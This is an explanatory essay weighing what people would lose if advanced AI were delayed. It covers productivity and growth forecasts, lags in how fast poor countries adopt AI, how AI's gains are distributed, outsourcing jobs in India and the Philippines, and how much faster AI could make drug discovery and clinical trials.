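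Acemoglu's estimate is a poor guide to what people would lose if advanced AI were delayed. He estimated how much realistic use of near-term AI would add to the economy, and we can infer little from that about systems that can do most economically valuable work. Most proposed delays would also let people keep using the AI they already have, so they would still get the gains he estimated.

### Productivity in late 2026

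American workers produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent within the quarter, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. Growth varies too much from quarter to quarter for a single quarter to show a trend. In March the bureau put average growth over the current business cycle at 2.2 percent, so growth over the past year was ordinary by recent standards.

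Productivity grew by about 3 percent a year at the peak of the 1990s computer boom and about 1.5 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, according to Project Syndicate's *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (2026). The current rate lies between the two, which would be consistent with AI having raised productivity growth somewhat or not at all.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of American work, and that people used it for a tenth of that, or about 1.4 percent of all work. With their range of savings per task, the formula above gives a total productivity gain of roughly 0.3 percent since 2024. Ordinary fluctuations would hide a gain of that size, so we can't yet use productivity statistics to judge whether AI is about to transform the economy or has already had most of the effect it ever will.

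### What the newest forecasts show

Korinek and colleagues work at or with Anthropic, which makes its money from AI, but Jones's involvement makes it hard to dismiss them as ignorant of bottlenecks. They set out three scenarios for the United States without giving probabilities. They assume GDP would grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
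| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Yearly growth in the stock of ideas (1.67% without AI) | 1.69% | 1.76% | 2.02% |

The modest gain equals about ten months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, growth would exceed the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use. When they entered the typical answers into the model, it produced a GDP gain of 8.6 percent by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. But the public's expectations are weak evidence about what will happen.

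Even the extreme scenario is not an upper limit, because the model covers only office and other mental work, assumes no rapid progress in robots, and leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. In a separate 2026 model by Korinek, Davidson and others, that feedback produces explosive growth.

Economists as a group expect less. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records, and members of the public. The typical respondent in every group expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 and American GDP to grow by about 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters mostly predict about 2 percent.

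The survey also described a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work by 2030 and does it as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave this a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 under this scenario was 3.5 percent a year, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. An American economy growing at 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 would be a quarter larger by 2050. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that AI experts expected 5.3 percent growth in the same scenario.

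The economists pointed out that businesses took decades to make good use of electricity and personal computers, and that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Some expected ageing populations, trade wars or large numbers of people leaving work to hold growth back. These are good reasons to expect little extra growth by 2030, but they are less persuasive for 2050, twenty years after robots have learned to do nearly all factory work as cheaply as people. By then, few tasks would still hold back growth unless laws or customs kept people in the jobs. However, a forecast of 2 percent growth would have been about right through every earlier wave of technology.

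### Why experts disagree

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap between high and low forecasts largely to different expectations of AI. AI researchers usually expect systems that can do everything people can, while most economists expect gradual improvements. This fits the published models, since Davidson and Acemoglu were writing about different technologies.

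Karger and colleagues gave everyone they surveyed the same three descriptions of AI in 2030, and the economic forecasts still varied widely within each description. Most of the disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Better AI would therefore not settle the disagreement unless its effects also appeared in economic output.

Optimists and pessimists disagree about three assumptions in the growth equation. Optimists assume that machines will do nearly all physical work as well as mental work, that people can substitute cheap machine-made goods for scarce human work, and that new ideas won't become so hard to find that extra researchers are useless. If any one of these assumptions fails badly enough, growth stops accelerating, but the failure has to last for the pessimists to be right. An electricity shortage that ended after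 eight years would delay the boom without preventing it.

### A higher level or a faster rate

Many of these forecasts mix up two kinds of gain. AI could raise income once, after which growth would return to its old pace, or it could raise the growth rate permanently. The two look the same at first because an economy also grows faster while it is moving to a higher level of income.

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly all of the 15.4 percent growth comes from AI taking over more work each month. That cannot continue forever, because mental work makes up only 62 percent of the total in their model. Ideas grow only about a third of a percentage point faster than without AI, and this gain eventually fades because new ideas get harder to find. If robots did not then take over physical work, growth would fall back close to its old rate, though income would be much higher.

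The difference greatly affects how much people would lose from a delay. Take someone who earns $10,000 a year and whose income would grow 2 percent a year without AI. In one case, AI immediately raises their income by 20 percent and growth stays at 2 percent. In the other, AI permanently raises growth to 5 percent, with no immediate jump in income. The table shows what they lose in each case if AI arrives two years late.

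| Time from today | Loss with a one-time 20% rise | Loss with 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income after 1 year | $2,040 | $300 |
| Yearly income after 10 years | $0 | $920 |
| Yearly income after 30 years | $0 | $2,430 |
| Total over 30 years | $4,100 | $37,800 |

With the one-time rise, the person loses two years of the higher income and then catches up. With faster growth, their income stays almost 6 percent lower for the rest of their life, or a little over a year behind, and the gap in dollars keeps widening. Over thirty years, they lose about nine times as much as they would with the one-time rise. By then they would be earning more than $40,000 even with the delay, so each lost dollar would probably matter less to them.

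The comparison depends on age. Someone with five years to live would lose about $4,100 if the one-time rise were delayed, but about $2,600 if the faster growth were delayed. For most people now alive, a one-time rise that took forty years to arrive would be as good as permanent growth.

### What evidence would settle the question?

In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads, and how much it raises productivity where people use it. The three scenarios diverge mostly after 2027. American growth above 5 percent in 2029 would rule out the modest scenario, unless the economy was recovering from a recession. Growth near 2 percent would rule out the extreme scenario, but growth could still accelerate later.

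It will take longer to tell a lasting acceleration from a one-time rise. If bottlenecks persist, mental work will become very cheap while people spend a growing share of their income on physical work that still requires people, such as care for the elderly. Growth will slow once AI has spread through offices. The case for 30 percent growth depends on robots that can build more robots, mines and power stations at an increasing rate. That buildup would appear in statistics on industrial output and construction before it appeared in any measure of office productivity.

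## Would the gains reach poor people, and how soon?

In 1800, income per person in Britain was about five times as high as in Mali. Today it is about 25 times as high, because the inventions of the Industrial Revolution reached Mali so much later. Rafael Latham-Proença, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), opens *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) with this comparison, and he expects an AI boom to leave poor countries behind too, at least at first. If he is right, the people with the most to gain from advanced AI would wait longest for it, whether or not anyone delays it.

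### The same boom, some years later

Latham-Proença's model assumes that AI speeds up growth in frontier economies, the ones that adopt new technology first, and that poorer economies get the same boost after an adoption lag. This lag is the time between a technology's use in rich economies and its productive use in poorer ones.

He gives four reasons for the lag. AI is better at office work than at physical work, and office work makes up a much larger share of America's output than of Mali's. Robots and drones are expensive, and companies in poor countries pay higher interest on the loans to buy them. Machines also need steady electricity, internet connections and skilled managers. Low wages make automation less worthwhile too. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run, it saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, that worker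 costs $2,000, so the robot would lose its owner $48,000 a year.

The lag has a simple formula, which Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, derives from the point at which a machine becomes cheaper than a person:

D = h × log₂(R)

D is the lag in years, and h is the time it takes for the cost of a machine to halve. R, the poor country's disadvantage, is the cost of a machine relative to the cost of a worker there, divided by the same ratio in a frontier economy.

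Suppose a welding robot in a rich country has just become as cheap as a welder, at $10 a joint. In a poor country, a welder charges $2 a joint, while expensive loans and power cuts raise the robot's cost to $20. The robot costs ten times as much as the welder there, so R is 10. If its cost halves every three years, it falls to $10 after three years, $5 after six and $2.50 after nine, and reaches the welder's $2 after about ten.

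The comparison has to use the cost of a finished piece of work, because wages alone exaggerate the gap. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns, but also completes fewer accounts.

Latham-Proença's main case uses a lag of ten years. He checked it against a study by the economists Diego Comin and Marti Mestieri of how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries. Slow adopters got the internet, personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after fast ones. But once a technology arrived, countries outside the West used it about half as intensively as Western countries did, so he added a few years. He also takes lags of 15 and 20 years seriously.

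In the main case, machines take over all remaining human tasks in frontier economies within 15 years, and growth there rises from 2 to 18 percent a year. The 18 percent figure comes from an earlier economic model of full automation and is far above what most economists expect. The 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China get the same increase in growth ten years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. Each year of faster adoption would be worth about $42.6 trillion in present value, more than a third of what the world now produces in a year.

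The figure of "a fifth" compares two kinds of economic boom, so it doesn't imply ruin. The table uses his formulas to show average yearly income in these countries, starting from $4,200 today.

| Years after the frontier boom starts | No AI boost | Boost after ten years | Boost at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5,400 | $5,400 | $7,600 |
| 15 | $6,100 | $6,400 | $17,000 |
| 20 | $6,900 | $9,700 | $43,000 |
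| 25 | $7,800 | $22,000 | $108,000 |

Even with the lag, people end up nearly three times as rich as they would be without AI. But fifteen years after the boom starts in rich countries, AI has raised incomes in poorer ones by only about 4 percent. A woman of 30 in Dhaka would probably live to enjoy the boom, but her 65-year-old father might not.

The results depend heavily on how much work machines can do. If they take over only half of the remaining human tasks, frontier growth reaches 7.7 percent, and the lag leaves incomes at a little more than half of what they could have been, rather than a fifth. The model also requires robots that can do most physical work. Latham-Proença accepts that without such robots, poor countries could specialise in physical goods and his conclusions would change a lot.

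The assumption that the whole boost eventually arrives everywhere is more doubtful. Two centuries after the first factories, Mali still has not caught up with technologies that Britain adopted long ago. Armed conflict and corruption could make the boost smaller as well as later, a limit Latham-Proença acknowledges. A ten-year lag seems a reasonable guess for a typical person in Vietnam, but it is probably far too hopeful for someone in South Sudan.

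### A delay at the frontier

The $42.6 trillion is the value of getting AI into use a year sooner in poor countries while rich ones carry on as before. This is different from the cost to poor countries of delaying frontier AI by a year, because cheaper loans or a better electricity grid could speed up adoption without any change in the pace of AI research.

If rich countries delayed AI by a year and the lag stayed at ten years, the boom in poorer countries would start in year 11. By the same formulas, the delay would cost poorer countries about $33 trillion over the 25 years. The loss would be larger with a shorter lag, because more of the boom would fall within the period. Shared among 5.4 billion people, it is about $6,000 each, or nearly a year and a half of their present average income. This estimate depends on growth reaching 18 percent a year.

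Slower AI progress could also lengthen the lag, setting poor countries back further than rich ones. If a slowdown made machine costs halve every four years instead of every three, a country with a tenfold disadvantage would wait 13 years instead of 10, and people there would lose those three years on top of any delay at the frontier.

Progress in the poor country can offset part of a delay. Its government can build power stations and train engineers in the meantime, and wages can rise. Suppose the country halves its disadvantage every ten years whether or not AI slows down. A five-year delay at the frontier would then set it back by about four years, because it would be better prepared when the machines arrived.

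A delay would also keep the income gap between rich and poor countries smaller for a while, but poor people's incomes would be no higher.

### When savings follow the machines

Latham-Proença's model leaves out trade and capital flows between countries. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) focuses on capital flows. The simulation, from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, divides more than 150 countries into 17 regions. In each region, people work, save and retire; governments tax and spend; and companies choose between older technology and a newer kind that uses more capital and less labour.

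The main scenario speeds up automation tenfold. American companies adopt the new technology at once because their workers are expensive and capital is cheap. They need huge sums to build it, so investors everywhere can earn more by lending to them. A garment maker in Bangladesh must then pay a higher interest rate and may not build a second factory. People who expect to be rich later also save less now, which makes capital even scarcer.

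By 2050, the American economy is 71 percent larger than it would have been, but the world economy is almost the same size because losses in countries that don't automate roughly cancel out the gains in countries that do. Growth slows in China, India and Africa, and China cannot adopt the newest technology until 2046. The world as a whole gains later in the century.

In this simulation, delaying AI would help many people alive today. Without a delay, a 50-year-old in India would be poorer for decades because of the American boom, and might die before India's boom began.

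There are good reasons to think Benzell and Ye's result is too bleak. China already uses large numbers of factory robots, which is why Latham-Proença treats it as a frontier economy. Benzell and Ye's main scenario also assumes that AI raises productivity about as much as past automation did. If AI also led to many new discoveries, there would be more output to invest, and poor countries could copy some of the discoveries for free. Chatbots also need little local capital, unlike robots.

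Still, AI could plausibly draw capital away from poor countries. Latham-Proença also expects money to flow from poor countries to rich ones during the boom. *People, Power, and AI*, a paper by Melamed and Ladd supported by the United Nations Foundation, reports that AI companies received more than 60 percent of the world's venture capital in 2025, and that three-quarters of that went to American firms. But venture capital is only a small part of world investment, and much of this money would never have gone to Bangladesh, so these figures don't show that poor countries have lost any investment.

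### Who saves time with AI now

AI already saves people time at work, and nearly all the value of that time goes to rich countries. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, used records of about a million conversations at a time with Anthropic's Claude. For each country they calculated:

value of time saved = number of conversations × hours saved in each × local hourly wage

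Changing a piece of existing software takes about three and a half hours without AI and 18 minutes with it. At an American programmer's wage of about $51 an hour, using AI saves $165 each time.

In February 2026, the total came to $2.7 trillion a year across 86 countries. It equaled 4.2 percent of GDP in high-income countries, 0.6 percent in middle-income ones and 0.1 percent in low-income ones. The gap exists mainly because people in poor countries use AI much less for work. Low wages explain little of it, since they reduce a country's GDP as well as the value of an hour.

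People who use AI tend to be well paid already. In Tanzania, professionals make up less than 5 percent of workers but get almost all the time AI saves. The savings are less concentrated in the United States, where professionals still get 84 percent. AI is slowly reaching more kinds of workers. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the savings became less concentrated in 43 of 81 countries.

The $2.7 trillion is probably too high as a measure of extra output. Korinek and colleagues put the total productivity gain in the United States since 2024 at roughly 0.3 percent, far below 4.2 percent of GDP. Fan and Nguyen count every saved hour at full pay, even if the worker produces nothing in that time. They also relied on Claude's own estimates of the time saved and had to guess Claude's share of all AI use. Other assumptions about that share and the number of conversations give totals from $1.6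 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

The contrast between countries is more reliable than the total, but if Tanzanians mostly use other chatbots, an estimate of their gains based on Claude records would be too low.

User counts are more hopeful. *The Next Great Divergence*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), reports that AI reached 1.2 billion people in three years, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. That is still less than those countries' share of the world's population, which is more than 80 percent. In some rich countries, two in three people use AI, compared with about one in twenty in many low-income countries. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that, without strong government action, AI could widen gaps between countries in health and education as well as income.

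### Amodei's dream scenario

The most hopeful forecast for poor countries is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay about what could go right with AI. Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which the developing world's economy grows 20 percent a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the natural spread of new technology in health, energy, transport and other fields.

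Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year for long periods in the late 20th century, when officials chose good policies such as support for exporters. Amodei thinks countries advised by AI might grow that fast or faster. He also cites the mobile phone, which spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities because people wanted to buy it.

With growth of 20 percent a year, he writes, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present income per person in five to ten years. That is optimistic even on his own assumptions. He puts the region's income per person at about $2,000, which would grow to about $12,400 in ten years, slightly below China's level. Population growth of 2.5 percent a year would reduce that to less than $10,000. The change would still be very large. Someone living on $1.95 a day would escape extreme poverty in under three years if their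 income kept up with the average.

Amodei is less sure of this than of his medical forecasts. He points out that corruption and poverty reinforce each other, that governments may not want AI's advice, and that automation could make it harder for countries without factories to industrialise. He also stresses that 20 percent growth won't happen by default.

He expects better health to spread sooner than higher incomes. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. A single campaign can sometimes deliver a medical advance to millions of people, as when vaccination teams wiped out smallpox in the 1970s. A malaria vaccine that needed only one dose would be much easier to deliver than treatment for every new infection. Higher incomes also depend on things such as honest courts and a reliable power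 grid, which a campaign of that kind can't provide.

His forecast and Latham-Proença's differ most for the first ten years. The spread of phones is a better guide to how fast people will get AI on a screen than to how fast a country will automate its farms and factories. A lag of a decade or more before national income rises seems more likely than growth of 20 percent a year soon after AI arrives.

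### How pay can fall while output rises

A country's average income can also rise while most of its people get poorer. The reason is that average pay depends on two things:

average pay = labour's share of income × output per worker

AI raises output but can reduce the share of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of the machines. If output rises by half while workers' share falls from 60 to 35 percent, average pay falls by about an eighth.

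In Benzell and Ye's main scenario, capital's share of American income grows from about 34 percent today to 60 percent in 2060. Output per worker would have to rise by about 65 percent to keep average pay where it was, and in the simulation it rises by more than that, so most people gain. Low-skilled Americans born in 2020, defined as the bottom 76 percent of earners, are 49 percent better off over their lifetimes than they would be with ordinary technology. But by 2060 their yearly pay has grown by only $10,000 on average, while the top 4 percent earn $350,000 more a year.

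A second scenario is much worse for ordinary workers. Benzell and Ye assume that companies need scarce, highly skilled people to get the most out of AI, and that it mainly replaces everybody else. The low-skilled group's share of national income then falls from 22 to 4 percent. Output would have to grow more than fivefold to keep their pay from falling, and it doesn't grow that much. All low-skilled Americans born before 2060 and all middle-skilled Americans born before 2035 are worse off. That means 96 percent of Americans now alive would be worse off.

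It is unclear how seriously to take this scenario. So far, AI at work has often helped weaker employees most. Fan and Nguyen cite an experiment in a customer-service call centre, where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average and by more among inexperienced staff. However, those agents kept their jobs, and an AI that handled the whole call would not help them.

Ownership matters more as labour's share of income falls, because only people with shares or a good pension get part of the income from machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If people still have to do some essential tasks, inequality rises at first and then falls back, because their work becomes the scarce part of production. If AI can do everything, inequality necessarily rises. Few people without capital could then earn much by working.

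### Paying for foreign AI

Poor countries have an extra problem, because most of the companies that would collect the profits are abroad. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) studies what happens when local businesses replace their workers with AI agents from a foreign supplier.

Suppose an accounting firm pays its staff $100 for a piece of work, and a foreign supplier's AI agent can do it at a cost of $20. If the supplier keeps half of the $80 saving, it charges $60. The firm saves $40 and can cut its prices, but $60 that used to go to local workers now leaves the country.

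Those workers could look for other jobs, but their pay would fall as more people competed for the same work. Levy Yeyati assumes that pay stops falling once it is so low that people would rather not work. In his model, any further use of foreign agents in local services after that point always reduces the country's income. The country's output at constant prices also falls if suppliers keep more than about 15 percent of the savings.

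Exporters are in a better position because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad, and the extra sales help pay for the agents. Suppliers would have to keep about 66 percent of the savings before the damage became certain.

Even when a country's income falls, its people may be able to buy more, because accounting and other services get cheaper. Competition between AI companies would also help by reducing the share that suppliers keep. The two thresholds come from accounts of Brazil's economy before generative AI, and Levy Yeyati has no data on what suppliers charge or how many workers they replace. His model describes a way poor countries could lose, but he doesn't show that any country has lost this way.

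### Taxes, transfers and aid

Rich countries could prevent much of the harm to their own workers. In a simulation by Benzell and Ye, paying every American adult $5,000 a year makes the bottom 76 percent of earners considerably better off and reduces GDP by only 2 to 3 percent by 2050, if the government funds it with a progressive income tax or a consumption tax. If one country alone uses a corporate tax instead, businesses move abroad and everyone in that country is worse off.

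A government in a poor country has far less to tax, because few of the people and companies that get rich from AI would owe it anything. It can tax local purchases of AI services, but that makes the services more expensive.

Large gains for its poorest citizens might therefore depend on money from abroad, and the amounts would be small for a booming rich country. The cash payments that Sahoo and colleagues describe would end most extreme poverty and cost about $318 billion a year worldwide. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI would add about $11 trillion a year to output in the United States alone by 2030, and 3 percent of that would cover the payments.

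Greater wealth would make it easier for rich countries to give, but they can already afford those payments and have not made them. Melamed and Ladd call for new taxes on the gains from AI, stronger social protection and international funding for digital infrastructure. They complain that governments focus far more on data centres than on how people will share the gains.

### Jobs in Manila and Bangalore

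In poorer countries, workers who serve foreign customers from call centres and back offices are among the first to compete directly with AI. Low wages protect many other workers there from being replaced by robots, but they don't protect a call-centre agent in Manila. An American company can replace her with software in its own data centre, even if the power supply in the Philippines is unreliable.

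The Philippine industry is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (November 2026), which reports that employment is still rising and that the difficulty is creating enough entry-level jobs. Earlier, in July, *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reported that revenue from service exports was still rising but job growth had slowed.

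India looks worse. Its outsourcing industry employs nearly six million people, according to the Chinese news report *AI冲击亚洲外包产业* (Huang, 2026). Tata Consultancy Services, one of the country's largest IT companies, cut 12,000 jobs in 2025, the most in its history. India's top IT companies together added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2025–26 financial year, compared with thousands a year earlier. A recruitment executive told reporters that two or three people with AI can now do data entry that used to take ten.

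It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown AI has caused, because weak foreign demand could also stop companies from hiring. But exports that grow without new jobs are what one would expect if each worker could serve more customers.

In richer countries, the clearest warning signs also concern entry-level workers. Melamed and Ladd cite early evidence from law and finance firms that AI is doing research and drafting that junior staff used to do. Most companies surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia have so far reported no measurable effect on employment, according to Fan and Nguyen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's forecast that AI will disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He wrote this in January, so it is too early to judge the forecast, and "disrupt" could mean anything from a new way of working to losing the job.

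Young people in poor countries have particular reason to worry about AI. Melamed and Ladd point out that many of these countries already have far more young people looking for work than good jobs. In an ageing country such as Japan, AI could fill jobs that nobody is available to do, but in Nigeria it would be more likely to compete with people for work.

### Could cheaper goods make up for lost pay?

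The best argument that AI would at first leave many living people worse off combines these effects. For half a century, countries escaped poverty by selling the work of low-paid people to rich countries, first in factories and later in offices. They used the earnings to buy better machines and moved on to better-paid work. If AI takes over the low-paid work, countries that have not yet started on this path will no longer be able to. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that labour-saving technology could reverse what developing countries gained from joining the world economy. Meanwhile, higher interest rates would make it harder for them to invest in anything else. The benefits of automation might come 15 or 20 years later, too late for an older worker who lost a job at the start.

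If AI were delayed, the same jobs would still be at risk later, but some people could finish their careers first, and governments would have time to build a safety net. Melamed and Ladd argue that societies adapt more easily to slower change.

The most persuasive reply is that people benefit from AI as consumers as well as earners. A nurse in rural Kenya can ask a chatbot about an unusual rash even if her country has automated nothing. A farmer who has never met an agronomist can send a chatbot a photograph of a diseased leaf and get similar advice for the price of a mobile connection. These benefits barely show up in national income accounts, because the advice is nearly free. New medicines and better seeds would also reach countries that can't produce them.

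Lower prices can make up for a small fall in pay. Suppose a family spends $100 a month, of which $20 goes on phone service, medicine and private lessons. If AI halves the price of those things, the family can buy everything it bought before for $90, so it is better off unless its income falls by more than 10 percent. Savings of this size would replace only a small part of a call-centre worker's wages if she lost her job.

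The poorest families spend most of their money on food, so cheap software saves them little. AI that makes farming more productive would help them more, but it has to work through seeds, fertiliser and roads. Latham-Proença adds that even cheap new technologies are of little use to people who can't afford them, so people in poor countries would still need higher incomes.

The argument that poor people would gain from cheaper goods is strongest for those in extreme poverty, many of whom farm small plots or do casual work. They have no office jobs to lose, and their labour is too cheap for robots to replace soon. They could still suffer if higher interest rates slowed local growth or if relatives in the city lost their jobs. On balance, early AI would probably help them a little through advice and medicine, and the large gains would come much later, if at all.

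Office workers and recent graduates in middle-income countries have more to fear from advanced AI. For many of them, especially the older ones, a delay of a few years could be a net benefit. But a child in the same city could easily lose from it, because the delay would postpone a boom that the child would have many years to enjoy.

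## How soon could AI relieve chronic illness, pain and mental illness?

A new drug typically takes more than 13 years to get from the laboratory to patients, and designing it takes only a third of that time. AI has already made design much faster, but it has done little so far to speed up trials in people, which took longer in 2025 than in 2024. Unless trials get faster, people in chronic pain today will wait until the mid-2030s or later for new drugs that advanced AI discovers, even if nobody delays the AI.

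### From a target to a medicine

Most drugs act on a particular molecule in the body, called the target. In 1990, for example, researchers found that levels of a signalling molecule called CGRP rise during migraine attacks, so blocking CGRP became a possible treatment. Chemists then search for a substance that acts on the target, and adjust the substance until it is potent and lasts long enough in the body. After safety tests in animals, Phase 1 trials check the drug's safety in a small group of people. Phase 2 trials test whether it helps patients, and Phase 3 trials try to confirm the result in a larger group. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug for sale.

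*Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) reviews many estimates of how long these steps take and how many drugs get through them. The figures below come from a 2010 model by Steven Paul and colleagues, who used data from 13 large companies.

| Step | Years | Share that pass | Does AI shorten it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a substance that acts on the target | 1 | 80% | Yes |
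| Choosing the most promising version | 1.5 | 75% | Yes |
| Improving it | 2 | 85% | Yes |
| Animal and other safety tests | 1 | 69% | A little |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | Hardly |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | Hardly |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | Hardly |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 91% | Mainly the paperwork |

A drug project has to pass every step, so its chance of success is the product of the pass rates at each step. Only about 4 percent of projects produce a medicine. Among drugs that reach Phase 1 trials, about 12 percent become medicines. More than half of the failures in Phases 2 and 3 happen because the drug doesn't work well enough.

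Newer figures are worse. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts the success rate from Phase 1 onwards at 6.7 percent for 2014 to 2023. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 10.5 years from Phase 1 to approval for 2011 to 2020, compared with eight in the table. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 a year earlier. Enrolling patients took more than 16 months, and companies lost more time between trials.

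The table also leaves out the search for a drug target, which can take longer than everything in it. The first drug to block CGRP's action went on sale in 2018, 28 years after the finding about migraine attacks.

### What tenfold faster discovery would save

Suppose a team has a target for a new painkiller, starts work in January 2027 and succeeds at every step. AI makes the three design steps s times as fast and changes nothing else. The number of years until patients can get the drug is then:

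T = 4.5/s + 9

If AI makes design 10 times faster, design takes a little over five months instead of four and a half years. This cuts the total time by 30 percent, from 13.5 years to about 9.5. Testing and approval would still take nine years even if design were instant.

| What gets faster | Years to patients | Drug available |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 | Mid-2040 |
| Design, tenfold | 9.5 | Mid-2036 |
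| Design and animal tests, tenfold | 8.6 | Mid-2035 |
| Design tenfold, with trials and approval in one year | 2.5 | Mid-2029 |

With the slower trials of 2011 to 2020, tenfold faster design would cut the total from 16 years to 12.

Cheaper design would also let companies try many more drugs at once, but they would still have to pay for the trials. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports that when Ben Liu, the head of the trials company Formation Bio, offered a promising drug to a pharmaceutical firm, the firm replied that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. Liu has a business interest in this view, but no one disputes that trials are expensive.

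New uses for old drugs can reach patients much sooner than new drugs. In February 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill already on sale, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. American regulators authorised that use in November. A similar find for depression or back pain could help people within a few years, because doctors would already know a good deal about the drug's safety.

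For entirely new drugs, a delay to advanced AI would make little difference to patients before the mid-2030s unless trials also became much faster. Most of the new drugs that will reach patients by then are already being tested in humans or animals, and Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* argues that AI will probably do little for drugs already in human trials.

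### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, biology and medicine would make the progress that would otherwise take human scientists 50 to 100 years. He applies the same forecast to mental illness. He guesses that researchers would find cures or very effective treatments for depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, schizophrenia and addiction, though he stresses that he is not an expert in psychiatric disease.

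He doesn't think intelligence removes every obstacle. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, good data are scarce, living things are hard to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. But he argues that a few inventions, roughly one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. They include better microscopes and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which let scientists measure or change living things in new ways.

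Amodei thinks that more talent would produce such inventions at least ten times as often. The same few scientists tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. AI systems could pursue many such ideas at once, designing experiments and directing robots or people to carry them out. He doesn't estimate a larger increase because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

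He blames much of the slowness of trials on weak drugs, and the statistics support him. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug's benefit, a simple trial needs roughly

n ≈ 16/d²

patients in each group, where d is the benefit divided by the usual spread in patients' scores. Antidepressants have a d of about 0.3, so a trial needs around 180 patients per group. A drug that worked three times as well would need only 20.

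Amodei also points to the Covid-19 vaccines, which took an average of seven months to go from the start of trials to emergency authorisation. Vaccines approved in the previous five years had typically taken more than nine years. If excellent drugs could get through trials and approval in about a year, a team with AI could make three successive attempts in a little over seven years. If trials took as long as usual, a team whose first drug failed in Phase 2 would find out after about five and a half years, and a successful second drug would reach patients about 15 years after the start. The prediction of 5 to 10 years therefore depends at least as much on faster trials as on faster discovery.

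### Slow trials and poor models

Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for better trials, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that better drugs would make trials succeed more often without making them much quicker to run. She thinks Amodei confuses a higher success rate with faster trials.

Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone in much the same way, so researchers can predict unusually well which drugs will work. About 84 percent of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 percent for all diseases. Yet only two new drugs are in late-stage trials. A company has to show that its drug prevents fractures. Because fractures are fairly rare, it must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

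The objection also applies to other slow diseases, since a drug that protects joints or hearing may need years to show a benefit, however well designed it is. The objection is less persuasive for migraine, depression and most pain, because patients can report within weeks whether they feel better. Safety takes longer to test, and international guidelines recommend following at least 100 patients for a year before a drug for long-term use goes on sale. Trials in these conditions could become much shorter, but a new drug that people take for years would still need more than a few months of testing.

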